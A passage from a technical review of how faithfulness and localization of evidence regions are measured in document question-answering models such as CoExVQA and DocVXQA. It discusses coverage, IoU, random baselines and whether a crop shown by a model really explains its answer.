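| No match | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The reported figure is about 86% correct, which includes the two partial cases. But the localization scores exclude the 14 questions without a match, so the more relevant figure is 170 correct regions out of 186, or 91%. Of those 186 regions, 14 (7.5%) are wrong. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 12%.

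Errors at this rate cannot explain a mean coverage of 0.37, because a model that got no credit on a tenth of the questions could still reach 0.9. But the audit doesn't test how tightly the gold regions fit, because a region that spans a long line counts as correct if it contains the answer.

The team also annotated 300 examples by hand, 200 of them for training, and retrained the model. ANLS rose from 0.43 to 0.48. They consider this a marginal gain and a sign that the quality of the gold regions is not the main obstacle. That conclusion fits the audit, but the experiment adds little support for it. The training set has about 37,000 examples, so it would be surprising if correcting 200 of them raised ANLS by five points, and comparing one run before the correction with one run after it can't rule out chance.

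### How large should the box be?

Indrehus and colleagues trained CoExVQA's cropping version with several weights for the penalty on box area. On DocVQA, the runs with the smallest answer projector gave these results:

| Weight of area penalty | Coverage | IoU | AR | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 334.19 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 (chosen model) | 0.37 | 0.06 | 19.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
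| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Without the penalty, the model had by far the highest coverage because it drew very large boxes. For the gold region in the worked example, an AR of 334 would mean highlighting two thirds of the page. *GroundAnything* (2026) presents a model for locating objects and text in images, and uses a training reward to discourage the same shortcut. When the model is trained to read text, the reward penalizes boxes that take up more than 80% of the image without support from the reference regions.

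The boxes that covered most of the page had more than twice the coverage of the chosen model's boxes, but ANLS was slightly lower. A likely reason is that such a large crop magnifies the text very little, so the answer is inside the box but too small to read.

The model's answers were worst when it received the tightest predicted boxes. These boxes had a coverage of only 0.10 to 0.14, so most of them must have missed most of the answer. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that a tight crop can cut through characters, so that a 7 looks like a 1. But tightness alone can't be the main problem, because the model reached an ANLS of 0.87 when it received the gold region, which has an AR of 1.

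The runs also differed in other settings. For example, the weight of the answer loss was 0.25 in the two runs with the largest boxes and 1.0 in the two with the smallest. The table therefore shows that larger boxes were associated with better answers up to a point, but not how much of the change the area penalty caused.

The chosen model has the highest ANLS and accuracy in the table. The gold regions are so small that its boxes take up less than 3% of the page, even with an AR of 19.5. Selecting by IoU would instead favor the run with a penalty of 0.05, which answers fewer questions correctly. CoExVQA's masking version, which doesn't magnify the text, is a more extreme case. Its IoU of 0.16 is higher than that of any cropping run, but its accuracy is only 0.10.

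### Scoring a mask by the answers it allows

Souibgui and colleagues had no gold regions for DocVXQA, so they tested each mask by hiding everything outside it and having Pix2Struct answer from what remained. They reported the accuracy and ANLS of these answers, along with the share of the page left visible. A mask does well if it is small and still allows the correct answer. Unlike IoU, this test requires running a model.

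They compared DocVXQA with several other ways of making a heatmap. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers instead of using only the last one. A heatmap has no definite area until someone chooses a cut-off, above which a patch counts as highlighted, so they tried more than one for some of the methods. They tidied all the maps with the same steps. On DocVQA, the results were:

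| Method | Cut-off | Page share | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.05 | 38% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.10 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.50 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Attention rollout | 0.00001 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 18% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| ColPali | 0.50 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DocVXQA | 0.70 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| DocVXQA | 0.80 | 11% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

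Methods can be compared fairly only when they show similar shares of the page. When about a fifth of the page is visible, ANLS is 0.54 with DocVXQA's mask and 0.32 with last-layer attention. Attention needs 38% of the page to match what DocVXQA achieves with 11%. Grad-CAM does worse with 18% of the page than attention does with 4%. Souibgui and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM doesn't suit models that write an answer token by token. They had to compute a map for each token and combine the maps.

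DocVXQA has an advantage in this test because it is trained to produce masks from which Pix2Struct can answer, while the attention and Grad-CAM maps are not. Their low scores show that the highlighted patches are not enough to answer from, but the model may still have used those patches when given the whole page. A heavily masked page also looks unlike the pages Pix2Struct was originally trained on, which can lower the score even if the relevant words are visible.

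Page share can also make a highlight seem more selective than it is. DocVXQA's tidying step discards blank patches, so what remains is mostly text. If text fills a third of a page, a highlight covering 23% of the page, all of it text, contains 69% of the words, so it saves a reader who has to check it much less reading than the page share suggests.

These scores also don't measure whether a mask includes the context a reader needs to understand the answer. The version of DocVXQA without the ColPali term leaves that context out, yet its ANLS of 0.36 at 2% of the page is a reasonable compromise by these scores alone, since attention had a lower ANLS with ten times as much of the page. For a question about the total foreign exchange used for raw materials, the model correctly answered "450.4" both with this narrow mask and with the mask trained to include context. The two masks get the same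 answer score, although only the wider one can help a reader see why 450.4 is the right number.

### Context and the shape of the highlight

The same weakness is worse in the scores based on gold regions. A box that contains only the number "$180,000" can score 1, the best possible result, on coverage, IoU and AR, even though it leaves out the words that identify the number as the total. This is because the gold region marks only where the answer is written, and those words are usually outside it.

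Adding those words lowers the scores. The gold region on the example page might be a number in a table, with its row label at the left end of the same line and its column heading further up. If a box must be 500 pixels wide to include the label, its area is 10,000 pixels and its IoU falls to 0.2. It might have to be 320 pixels high to include the heading as well. Its IoU would then be 0.0125 and its AR 80, and it would cover 16% of the page, mostly other rows and columns.

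A highlight in separate pieces avoids this problem. Three patches of 100 by 20 pixels, on the number, the label and the heading, cover 6,000 pixels in total, giving an AR of 3. But their IoU is 0.33, no better than that of the misplaced box that cut the answer in half.

Indrehus and colleagues therefore argue that an AR well above 1 is not necessarily a fault, since the extra area may be sensible context. That is true, but AR doesn't distinguish useful context from irrelevant area, so a box with an AR of 15 may include the row label, an unrelated paragraph or blank paper. Coverage doesn't penalise extra context. *ScreenParse* (2026), a paper on locating buttons and other elements on computer screens, reports coverage for datasets that annotate only a few targets per image, and DocVQA's gold regions are similarly sparse. But coverage also doesn't penalise irrelevant area, as the whole-page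 highlight shows.

Some newer datasets define the gold region at several sizes. The benchmark in *DRISHTIKON* (2025), which covers documents such as government circulars and memos, has regions for blocks, lines, words and points. The choice changes the scores considerably. On the example page, suppose the number belongs to a line of 600 by 20 pixels in a block of 600 by 200, and the box of 300 by 100 pixels lies inside the block:

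| Gold region | Coverage | IoU | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0.07 | 15 |
| Line | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| Block | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Coverage falls as the gold region grows, while IoU rises, even though the highlight stays the same.

*M3Grounder* (Venna, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June, replaces boxes with masks that follow the text pixel by pixel. Boxes fit badly when text is slanted or curved. For a strip of text 200 pixels long and 20 high, tilted at 45 degrees, the smallest upright box is about 156 pixels on each side and has six times the strip's area. The box's coverage is 1, but its IoU with a mask of the strip is only 0.17, and no upright box that contains all the text has a higher IoU.

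In M3Grounder, a vision-language model writes the answer and inserts a special marker after each part that needs evidence. Three small networks convert the model's internal vector for the marker into instructions for a separate segmentation module, which draws one mask each for the phrase, line and block. Because each part of the answer gets its own masks, the highlight can have several pieces. During training, one penalty discourages the masks from spilling onto the background, and another keeps the phrase inside the line and the line inside the block.

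Venna and colleagues trained their model on a new dataset of 200,000 documents and 2 million questions, and built a test of 5,000 human-verified questions. The project page of *M3Grounder* (2026) reports results on this test as F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted evidence that is correct) with recall (the share of correct evidence that the model found). The best version scored 79.0 out of 100. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which writes box coordinates as text, scored 12.8, or 60.6 after fine-tuning. Much of the improvement over the original Qwen3-VL therefore seems to come from training on the task. The remaining 18 points are better evidence that using masks helps, though the test puts boxes at a disadvantage because its correct regions are masks.

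M3Grounder's F1 also rises with the size of the region, from 80.1 for phrases to 84.3 for lines and 87.5 for blocks. The project page attributes this to the model's effective use of wider context. A simpler explanation is that the same position error lowers IoU less when the region is larger. A vertical shift of 5 pixels reduces IoU to 0.60 for text 20 pixels high, but only to 0.95 for a block 200 pixels high.

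M3Grounder's masks can show the evidence more precisely than CoExVQA's boxes, but the model doesn't use them to answer. It writes each part of the answer before the marker that leads to the mask. Retraining the segmentation module alone could therefore raise the masks' coverage and IoU without changing any answers.

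## Do better regions on correct answers show that the regions are faithful?

Indrehus and colleagues sorted the 4,955 validation questions into three groups by the ANLS of their best CoExVQA model's answers, then averaged coverage, IoU and AR within each group. An answer counts as correct if its ANLS is at least 0.75, neutral from 0.5 up to 0.75, and incorrect below 0.5.

| Group | Questions | Mean ANLS | Coverage | AR | IoU |
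|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,968 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 12.9 | 0.13 |
| Neutral | 386 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 21.0 | 0.04 |
| Incorrect | 2,601 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 24.3 | 0.02 |
| All | 4,955 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 19.5 | 0.06 |

When the model answers correctly, its boxes cover 5.4 times as much of the gold region as when it answers incorrectly, and they are about half as large relative to that region. Based on this gap, Indrehus and colleagues claim that the boxes are faithful and not "arbitrary region selections".

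The definition of a correct answer is slightly lenient. Only about 1,660 answers match an accepted answer exactly, so about 300 in the correct group do not. But the gap in coverage is far too large to depend on the exact definition.

### What the gap is evidence for

CoExVQA's decoder receives only the crop, so it must get the answer from there or guess it from what it learned in training. Coverage rises from 0.13 to 0.26 to 0.70 across the three groups as the answers improve. If the decoder mostly guessed, coverage would be similar in all three, because it would be right about equally often whether or not the box contained the gold region. Box size doesn't seem to explain the rise, since a larger box should cover more by chance, yet the group with the lowest coverage has the highest AR. This suggests that CoExVQA's success depends on whether it has found the answer.

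This is good evidence that the decoder uses the contents of the box. But the claim about arbitrary selection concerns the earlier step of choosing the box. A decoder that sees only the box will usually fail when the box misses the answer, however the model chose the box.

*DVQA* (2018), which introduced a dataset of questions about charts, used the same connection to diagnose errors. One of its models read text only from a predicted box, and its answers were often close to the correct text but didn't match it. More than half of the boxes were within 32 pixels of the right position, but many did not fully enclose the text. Since a poor box led to a poor answer, the paper could trace low accuracy to the boxes. This is a good way to find out why a model fails, and it doesn't require the boxes to be faithful in any further sense.

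### Random boxes also look better on correct answers

A constructed example shows how little the gap depends on careful selection. Suppose a program places boxes at random, without using the question, and they contain the answer 3% of the time. A reader who sees only the box is right 90% of the time when the answer is inside and 2% of the time when it isn't. For 10,000 questions, these invented rates give:

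| | Answer in box | Answer not in box | Total | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 270 | 194 | 464 | 0.58 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 9,506 | 9,536 | 0.003 |

Although the boxes are arbitrary by construction, their coverage is 0.58 (270 ÷ 464) on correct answers and 0.003 (30 ÷ 9,536) on incorrect ones. The difference is slightly larger than CoExVQA's 0.57, and the ratio is about 185, compared with CoExVQA's 5.4.

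The ratio is especially misleading. Let a be the reader's accuracy when the box contains the answer, and let h be the number of such boxes. Then a·h of them lead to correct answers and (1 − a)·h to incorrect ones. Dividing each by the size of its group gives the two mean coverages, and h cancels when one divides the first by the second:

ratio of coverages = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (number of incorrect answers ÷ number of correct answers)

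Worse boxes lead to more incorrect answers, so with the same reader, the ratio rises as the boxes get worse. A high ratio therefore can't be a sign of good selection.

CoExVQA's published averages also give a rough estimate of how often the model is right when its box contains the answer, if we assume that each box contains either the whole gold region or none of it. About 1,817 boxes would then contain the region, and the model would have answered 1,380 of those questions correctly (76%). Of the 3,138 questions where the box missed the region, it would have answered 588 correctly (19%).

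The 19% is surprisingly high for a decoder that sees only the box. Part of it must come from the simplifying assumption. For example, CoExVQA correctly read the sender's name "Page Callaham" from a box that contained only part of the gold region. Some gold regions are also misplaced, so a box on the real answer can count as a miss. The rest may be lucky guesses or answers the model found elsewhere on the page.

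This estimate also limits what we can conclude from the random-box example. If the reader were right on 76% of hits and 19% of misses, random boxes would have a mean coverage of 0.11 on correct answers and 0.01 on incorrect ones. The ratio would be 12, still more than twice CoExVQA's, but the difference would be much smaller, at about 0.10. With such a reader, a difference of 0.57 does require boxes that often cover the answer. But the overall coverage of 0.37 already shows that the boxes often do, without separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

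### A faithful box can lower the score

The gap also depends on low coverage when answers are incorrect, which need not mean that the boxes are unfaithful. For example, CoExVQA's box on the Virginia Slims line has no coverage but probably shows where the wrong answer came from. Indrehus and colleagues make the same point when they discuss errors, describing the decoding as faithful to the predicted region even when that region is wrong. If so, we would expect low coverage on incorrect answers from a faithful model that sometimes selects the wrong region.

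Another of their errors is harder to explain this way. For a question about a total bill, CoExVQA answered "$1,000.00" from a box with no readable text in it. The decoder can't have copied that figure from the box, so the box doesn't show where it came from. Coverage doesn't distinguish this box from the Virginia Slims box, although only the Virginia Slims box helps to explain its answer.

Conversely, a model might always find the right line but misread small print, as CoExVQA did when it wrote "10,646" for "10,596". If all its errors were like this, coverage would be the same for correct and incorrect answers, even though every answer came from its box.

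*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* advises against using gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation method should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and gold labels reflect what people think a model ought to do.

Work on models that crop and enlarge parts of an image while reasoning includes both approaches. *CodeV* (2025) uses GPT-4o to check whether any of a model's crops contains the object in the question, and calls the rate among correct answers a faithfulness score. The random boxes in the constructed example would get 58% on this measure, because the reader seldom answers correctly unless a box happens to cover the right region. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) measures whether the model's next step is consistent with what the crop shows, whether or not the crop contains the target. A model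 can therefore be faithful even when its crop misses the target. This seems right, since users most need to know what the model relied on when it is wrong.

### Easy pages

Boxes can also be better on correct answers even when they played no part in producing those answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes an extreme fictional case, a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. The highlights would look more sensible on correct outputs and help users decide which outputs to trust, but they wouldn't reflect the system's reasoning at all.

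A less contrived example, also with invented figures, needs only pages that differ in difficulty. Suppose one program answers questions from the whole page, another draws boxes, and they never exchange information. Each program succeeds on 90% of 100 easy pages, which have large print and little text, and on 10% of 100 hard pages. Among pages of equal difficulty, their successes are independent.

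| | Correct answers | Of these, answer in box | Incorrect answers | Of these, answer in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pages | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Hard pages | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All pages | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

Coverage is 0.82 on correct answers and 0.18 on incorrect ones, a larger difference than CoExVQA's. But coverage is 0.9 on easy pages and 0.1 on hard pages, whether or not the answer is correct. The whole gap arises because most correct answers come from easy pages and most incorrect ones from hard pages.

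Something similar happens with real models. In *LOCUS*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about small objects in photographs and also to locate the objects. The model answered from the whole image, so its answers did not have to depend on the boxes. Even so, the boxes had a higher mean IoU on questions it answered correctly. Accuracy increased with IoU and was lowest where the box missed the object. The results were broadly the same for Qwen3-VL-4B.

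Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where a small piece of a photograph belonged in the full picture. Its accuracy on V*Bench, the benchmark the questions came from, rose from 79.6% to 87.4%, although it still answered without cropping or drawing boxes. This suggests that locating things and answering questions about them rely on a shared skill, which is enough to make good boxes and correct answers occur together.

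The objection is weaker for CoExVQA because its decoder depends on the box. But easy pages could still widen the gap, since clear print helps the model both choose a box and read the text inside it.

The following table compares four constructed models. The second and third rows assume that the model always reads from its box.

| Constructed model | Coverage, correct | Coverage, incorrect | Role of the box |
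|---|---|---|---|
| Reads from a random box | 0.58 | 0.003 | Limits what the model can read, but its position is arbitrary |
| Always finds the right line, but sometimes misreads it | 1 | 1 | Source of every answer |
| Sometimes picks the wrong line, but copies it accurately | 1 | 0 | Source of every answer |
| Answers from the whole page while another program draws a box | 0.82 | 0.18 | None |

The second and third models have equally faithful boxes but opposite results on the gap. The fourth model's boxes are not faithful at all, yet its gap is larger than CoExVQA's.

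### How closely do grounding and correctness go together?

Other researchers have compared correctness with grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant part of an image. The strength of the connection varies a lot with what they measured.

The most informative comparison comes from Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. Their questions are about photographs, and they count an answer as well grounded if it depends on the annotated relevant objects. They report how many answers fall into each combination of good or bad grounding and correct or wrong answer. From these figures one can calculate grounding rates for correct and wrong answers on tests that resemble the training data:

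| Dataset | Model | Well grounded among correct answers | Well grounded among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | UpDn | 29% | 16% |
| GQA-CP-large | LXMERT | 29% | 13% |
| VQA-HAT-CP | UpDn | 22% | 25% |

On GQA-CP-large, both models were about twice as likely to be well grounded when they were correct, but 71% of their correct answers were still badly grounded. A reader can therefore infer very little from a gap between the groups about whether a particular correct answer is well grounded. On VQA-HAT-CP, a much smaller dataset, this relationship was slightly reversed. Reich and Schultz also cite earlier work in which grounding strongly predicted correctness, with the caveat that the choice of grounding measure can dramatically change the conclusion.

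The connection between better regions and correct answers is weaker for attention maps. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on pages of text turned into images, a task fairly close to document question answering. In the middle and later layers, the models attended much more to the relevant text than to the rest of the page, and the difference was almost as large when the answer was wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* found a similar pattern using evidence regions that people had marked.

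Many of the errors in the first of these studies seem to come from misreading the text rather than failing to find it. When Zeng and colleagues printed the relevant passages at 1.5 times the normal font size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again, its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. It got 219 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 55 wrong that it had previously got right. Highlights based on this model's attention would be only slightly better on correct answers than on incorrect ones. By the reasoning applied to CoExVQA, they would therefore seem less faithful than the random boxes in the constructed example.

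*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles, reports an intermediate result. Attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly, which would account for only about 12% of the variation. In the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, models were right just 35.7% of the time.

Correlations can be much higher across whole models than across individual questions. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and one of its faithfulness scores across eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 1. A stronger model is also likely to be better at both answering and grounding, just as an easy page makes both easier. In all eight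 models, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points higher than the share of visually grounded steps.

### Are the boxes on correct answers really tighter?

Larger gold regions also lower AR, so they could explain the lower AR on correct answers, which Indrehus and colleagues interpret as a sign of tighter, more focused boxes. Suppose CoExVQA drew a box of 20,000 pixels for every question. If the gold regions averaged about 1,550 pixels for correct answers and 820 for incorrect ones, with little variation within each group, AR would be about 12.9 and 24.4, which is almost exactly the published difference.

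Correct answers quite likely have larger gold regions. Titles and company names are often in large print, which is easier to find and read at CoExVQA's low resolution. The published examples of correct answers include the title "Addendum to Resume" and the company name "Johnson & Johnson and subsidiaries" from the top of a page.

Grouping by ANLS also favours long answers. Two wrong characters make "10,646" neutral but leave "Vanderbilt University" correct, with an ANLS of 0.90. Longer answers usually have larger gold regions, so sorting by ANLS can lower the AR of the correct group even if the model draws its boxes the same way.

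Most of the difference in mean IoU, 0.13 for correct answers against 0.02 for incorrect ones, repeats the difference in coverage, because every box that misses the gold region has an IoU of zero. It therefore adds little separate support. If each box again either contains the whole gold region or misses it, dividing mean IoU by mean coverage gives the average IoU of the boxes that contain it, which is 0.19 for correct answers and 0.13 for incorrect ones. Those boxes fit somewhat better when the answer is correct, but larger gold regions could explain that too.

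The simplest check would be to report page share for each group, since page share does not depend on the gold region. A comparison of coverage should also account for answer length and page type. A letterhead and a crowded table differ in print size, position and the number of similar entries nearby, all of which can affect both the box and the answer. DocVQA averages about four questions per page, so one could compare correct and incorrect answers on the same page. This would remove differences in scan quality and overall layout, though a heading would still be easier to find than a number in a table.

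### Comparing the boxes with chance

Comparing CoExVQA's boxes with randomly placed ones is a more direct test of whether they are arbitrary. A box that takes up 3% of the page and is placed uniformly at random has about a 3% chance of covering any given point in the gold region, so its expected coverage is about 0.03, whatever the size of that region. Boxes that must fit entirely on the page cover the centre more often than the edges, but this makes little difference. A box 30% as wide and 10% as high as the page still has less than a 5% chance of covering a point at the centre.

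CoExVQA's boxes take up less than 3% of the page, so an overall coverage of 0.37 is at least twelve times what chance would give. Even on incorrect answers, coverage is 0.13, more than four times chance if those boxes are no larger than the rest. This comparison with chance is much better evidence against arbitrary selection than the gap in coverage between correct and incorrect answers, and it doesn't require knowing which answers were correct.

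Uniformly random boxes are a weak opponent, however, because many land on blank paper. If text filled a third of the page and every box landed wholly on text, the expected coverage would be about 0.09, even if the model ignored the question. Two other baselines would be fairer:

- **Random text lines.** A program picks a line of text at random and draws a box around it, the same size as the model's box for that question. To beat this baseline, the model must do more than avoid blank paper.
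- **Shuffled boxes.** Each question gets the box that the model drew for another question. This keeps the model's usual sizes and positions, such as a preference for the top of the page. Shuffling only among questions about the same page also keeps the layout, so any remaining advantage must come from the question.

CoExVQA's 0.37 would probably beat both, but it is hard to guess by how much. The same-page shuffle could be a demanding test because the answers to questions about a form are often close together, so a box meant for one may partly cover another.

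*Visual CoT* (2024) ran a comparison of this kind, although it scored answers rather than coverage. Its model predicted a box, then answered from the cropped region and the full image. The team replaced the model's boxes with random boxes, centred boxes, and gold regions. ChatGPT graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Box | DocVQA | InfographicsVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.208 | 0.378 |
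| Centre | 0.220 | 0.366 |
| Chosen by the model | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Gold region | 0.774 | 0.778 |

On DocVQA, the model's own boxes clearly beat random and central ones. But random boxes also beat no box, so about a fifth of the improvement from 0.170 to 0.355 did not require finding the right region. On InfographicsVQA, a dataset of questions about information graphics, random boxes did slightly better than the model's own. Someone who compared the model's boxes only with no boxes would have concluded that the model's choice of region helped on both datasets.

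*Visual CoT* tried different boxes on the same questions, so easy pages and long answers can't explain the differences. The same is true of *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), which tested a newer model on questions about fine detail in photographs. Random boxes lowered the model's accuracy, while its own boxes gave 93.2%, close to the 93.7% with gold boxes.

The replacement should also look like something the model might have chosen. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) swapped the crops that models had requested for random crops, noise or blank images. The Qwen3-VL models lost much less accuracy with blank images than with random crops. In one example, the model treated the blank crop as a tool failure and went back to the original image. Using a blank replacement may therefore make the original crop seem less important than it is. The choice of replacement does not always change the conclusion,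 though. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) ranked models similarly whether it used regions from the wrong place, noise or masks over the relevant part.

Beating even the hardest of these baselines would show that a model picks its region to suit the question, but not that the region explains the model's answer. For example, the program that Indrehus and colleagues used to create the gold regions would have a coverage of 1 on every question, far above any chance level. But it finds those regions by searching for the accepted answer, regardless of how CoExVQA or any other model produces its answer.

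## Is an explanation faithful by design if the model reads only the region?

Indrehus and colleagues also call CoExVQA "faithful by construction" because its decoder generates the answer from the box without access to the rest of the page. This argument doesn't rely on coverage or any other score.

### What the restriction guarantees

If two pages have the same cropped region but differ everywhere else, CoExVQA's decoder receives identical input when asked the same question about both. It also gives identical answers, because Indrehus and colleagues generate text without random sampling. So when CoExVQA answers "893" from a box, the decoder can't have copied the number from a table elsewhere on the page. An attention map doesn't rule out such copying, because the model had the whole page available when it answered.

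Cropping alone doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Indrehus and colleagues also list Visual CoT as faithful by construction, but that model receives the full image along with the crop, so it could take its answer from outside the cropped region.

Even in CoExVQA, the guarantee covers only the last step. With x for the page, q for the question and b for the box, the model computes

b = Select(x, q)

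answer = Read(crop(x, b), q)

The model uses the whole page to choose the box. A change outside the box can't affect how the decoder reads a given crop, but it can move the box and so change the answer. The box therefore shows what the decoder read, but not why the model chose that region. For CoExVQA, choosing the region is also the harder part of the task.

### Which number is the total?

A page might list four costs, of $22,000, $38,000, $45,000 and $75,000, with a total of $180,000 below them. The question is "What is the total amount?" One selector looks for the word "total" and follows the row to the number. Another picks the largest amount on the page, and a third picks the last one. All three crop the page to "$180,000", and the decoder returns that number. The boxes are identical, so they have the same coverage, IoU and AR.

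If the next page has a credit limit of $250,000 printed below the total, the second and third selectors will crop to the credit limit, and the decoder will probably answer "$250,000". The crop will look as convincing as before, because it shows a dollar amount in reply to a question about one.

Souibgui and colleagues observed this behavior in their own example, a page with a total of $180,000. They tested several explanation methods by showing the model only the regions each one highlighted, and it answered correctly for every method except Grad-CAM. They warn that a correct answer doesn't mean the highlights are good. Such a decoder outputs the digits, but the selector alone determines that they are the total.

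### When the selector settles the answer

Researchers had already found this problem in image and text classifiers where a selector chooses part of the input and a predictor classifies from that part alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that L2X, a model of this kind whose two parts learn together, recognized handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

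The selector classifies the digit from the whole image, then picks a pixel whose position the predictor has learned to associate with that digit. The predictor relies on position because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The image has 784 pixels, which is more than enough positions to encode ten digits. Although the pixel was the predictor's only input, it doesn't help a person see why the image is a 3 and not an 8.

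Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by training a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly selected pixels, so it could not learn what L2X's positions meant. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, about as good as guessing.

This trick is harder for a document model because its answers are free text. The proof that one feature is enough applies to classification with no more classes than features. With 512 patches, the position of a single patch can distinguish at most 512 answers, far too few for all the names, dates and amounts in DocVQA. CoExVQA's cropping version also hides the crop's original position from the decoder, and its training pulls the box towards the gold region. The trick might still work for questions with a few likely answers, but it probably doesn't account for many of CoExVQA's correct answers.

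Jethani and colleagues describe another failure that applies much better to documents. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying. A selector can use the blood test to choose between the two and then show only the scan, so the explanation omits a test that influenced the prediction. They proved that when decisions branch in this way, a penalty on the number of selected features favours leaving out such a test. In experiments on artificial data, L2X selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

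Like the blood test, the word "total" on the page of costs determines where to look, but a penalty on area encourages the model to leave it out of the highlight. When Souibgui and colleagues trained DocVXQA without the ColPali term, its masks shrank to the answer alone. Adding that term brings back context by favouring words that match the question, so it would tend to highlight "total" even if the selector had simply picked the largest number.

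Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, note that researchers usually call a highlight faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. They argue that this standard is too weak, because the selector may already have made the decision. In their invented example, a model classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which then also predicts negative. This could also happen in DocVXQA, because the model processes the full page before it chooses the mask.

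Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights in existing text models carried hidden information. A classifier that saw only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves, could often predict a model's decision better than chance. For news stories on four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Sports and business stories may have their most telling words in different places.

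### Can training or testing fix this?

Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor on random selections and training the selector to choose inputs that this predictor can use. Their method, REAL-X, had an accuracy of 93.8% on the digits, slightly below L2X, but EVAL-X reached 86.7% from the pixels REAL-X selected. On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature. Two radiologists ranked its selections on 50 chest X-rays well above those of three jointly trained methods.

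The page of costs shows why this could help with documents. Suppose a reader model is trained on random crops. When a crop shows one of the five amounts without its label, that amount is the total only one time in five. If nothing else distinguishes the amounts, the reader should give the visible one a probability of 0.2, for a cross-entropy loss of 1.6. When the crop also shows the word "total", the probability can approach 1 and the loss can approach 0. Including the label therefore lowers the selector's total loss, provided the penalty for the extra area is below 1.6. If the selector and reader are trained together instead, the reader learns to treat whichever amount is visible as the total, so including the label only adds area.

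This would suit DocVXQA better than CoExVQA, because DocVXQA's mask can include a distant label, while CoExVQA's training target is a box around the line that contains the answer.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) later found weaknesses in EVAL-X as a test. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, they trace the problem to explanations that predict more than their visible contents should allow. The bare "$180,000" is an example. As one of five unlabelled amounts, it has a 20% chance of being the total, but knowing that a good selector chose it makes this almost certain. Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank explanations without such hidden information above those with it, and developed a score, STRIPE-X, that does. They used STRIPE-X to find hidden information in explanations that large language models had generated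 for classifying film reviews.

Newer models that explain themselves also have this problem. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, studied neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and highlight part of each graph as an explanation. They found that many of these networks can classify as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their labels. Such explanations can arise in ordinary training, and an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of sensitive information. Azzolin and colleagues developed a measure of faithfulness that detected both kinds.

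Jacovi and Goldberg suggest changing the order of the steps instead. The model first answers from the full input, then selects a part of it and checks that this part alone leads to the same answer. This keeps the accuracy of the unrestricted model. The check would reject one of DocVXQA's published masks, for a question about a delivery point, because the model answered "miops Reid" from the full page and "shipping pound" from the masked one. The accepted answer was "phipps bend".

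But the check would accept a crop that shows only "$180,000", because the model returns that number from the crop as well. Jacovi and Goldberg recognize that many highlights can pass and that the selector needs another criterion to find a meaningful one. They claim only that the highlight supports the answer, not that it includes everything the model used.

### The heatmap blocks nothing

CoExVQA offers a heatmap to explain how it chose the box. The heatmap is meant to show which parts of the page are relevant to the question, so on the page of costs it might highlight the word "total". Indrehus and colleagues argue that because the decoder receives only the selected region, the heatmap and the box together faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. This argument holds for what the decoder reads from the box, but not for the heatmap, which the model uses earlier, while the whole page is still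 available.

They tried four ways of adjusting the patch vectors E with the heatmap H before predicting the box. Setting H to zero for one patch shows what each method does to patches that the heatmap marks as irrelevant. In the table, α is a number the model learns, T is a transformed copy of E, and a is the heatmap rescaled to sum to 1. As before, s and t are small networks.

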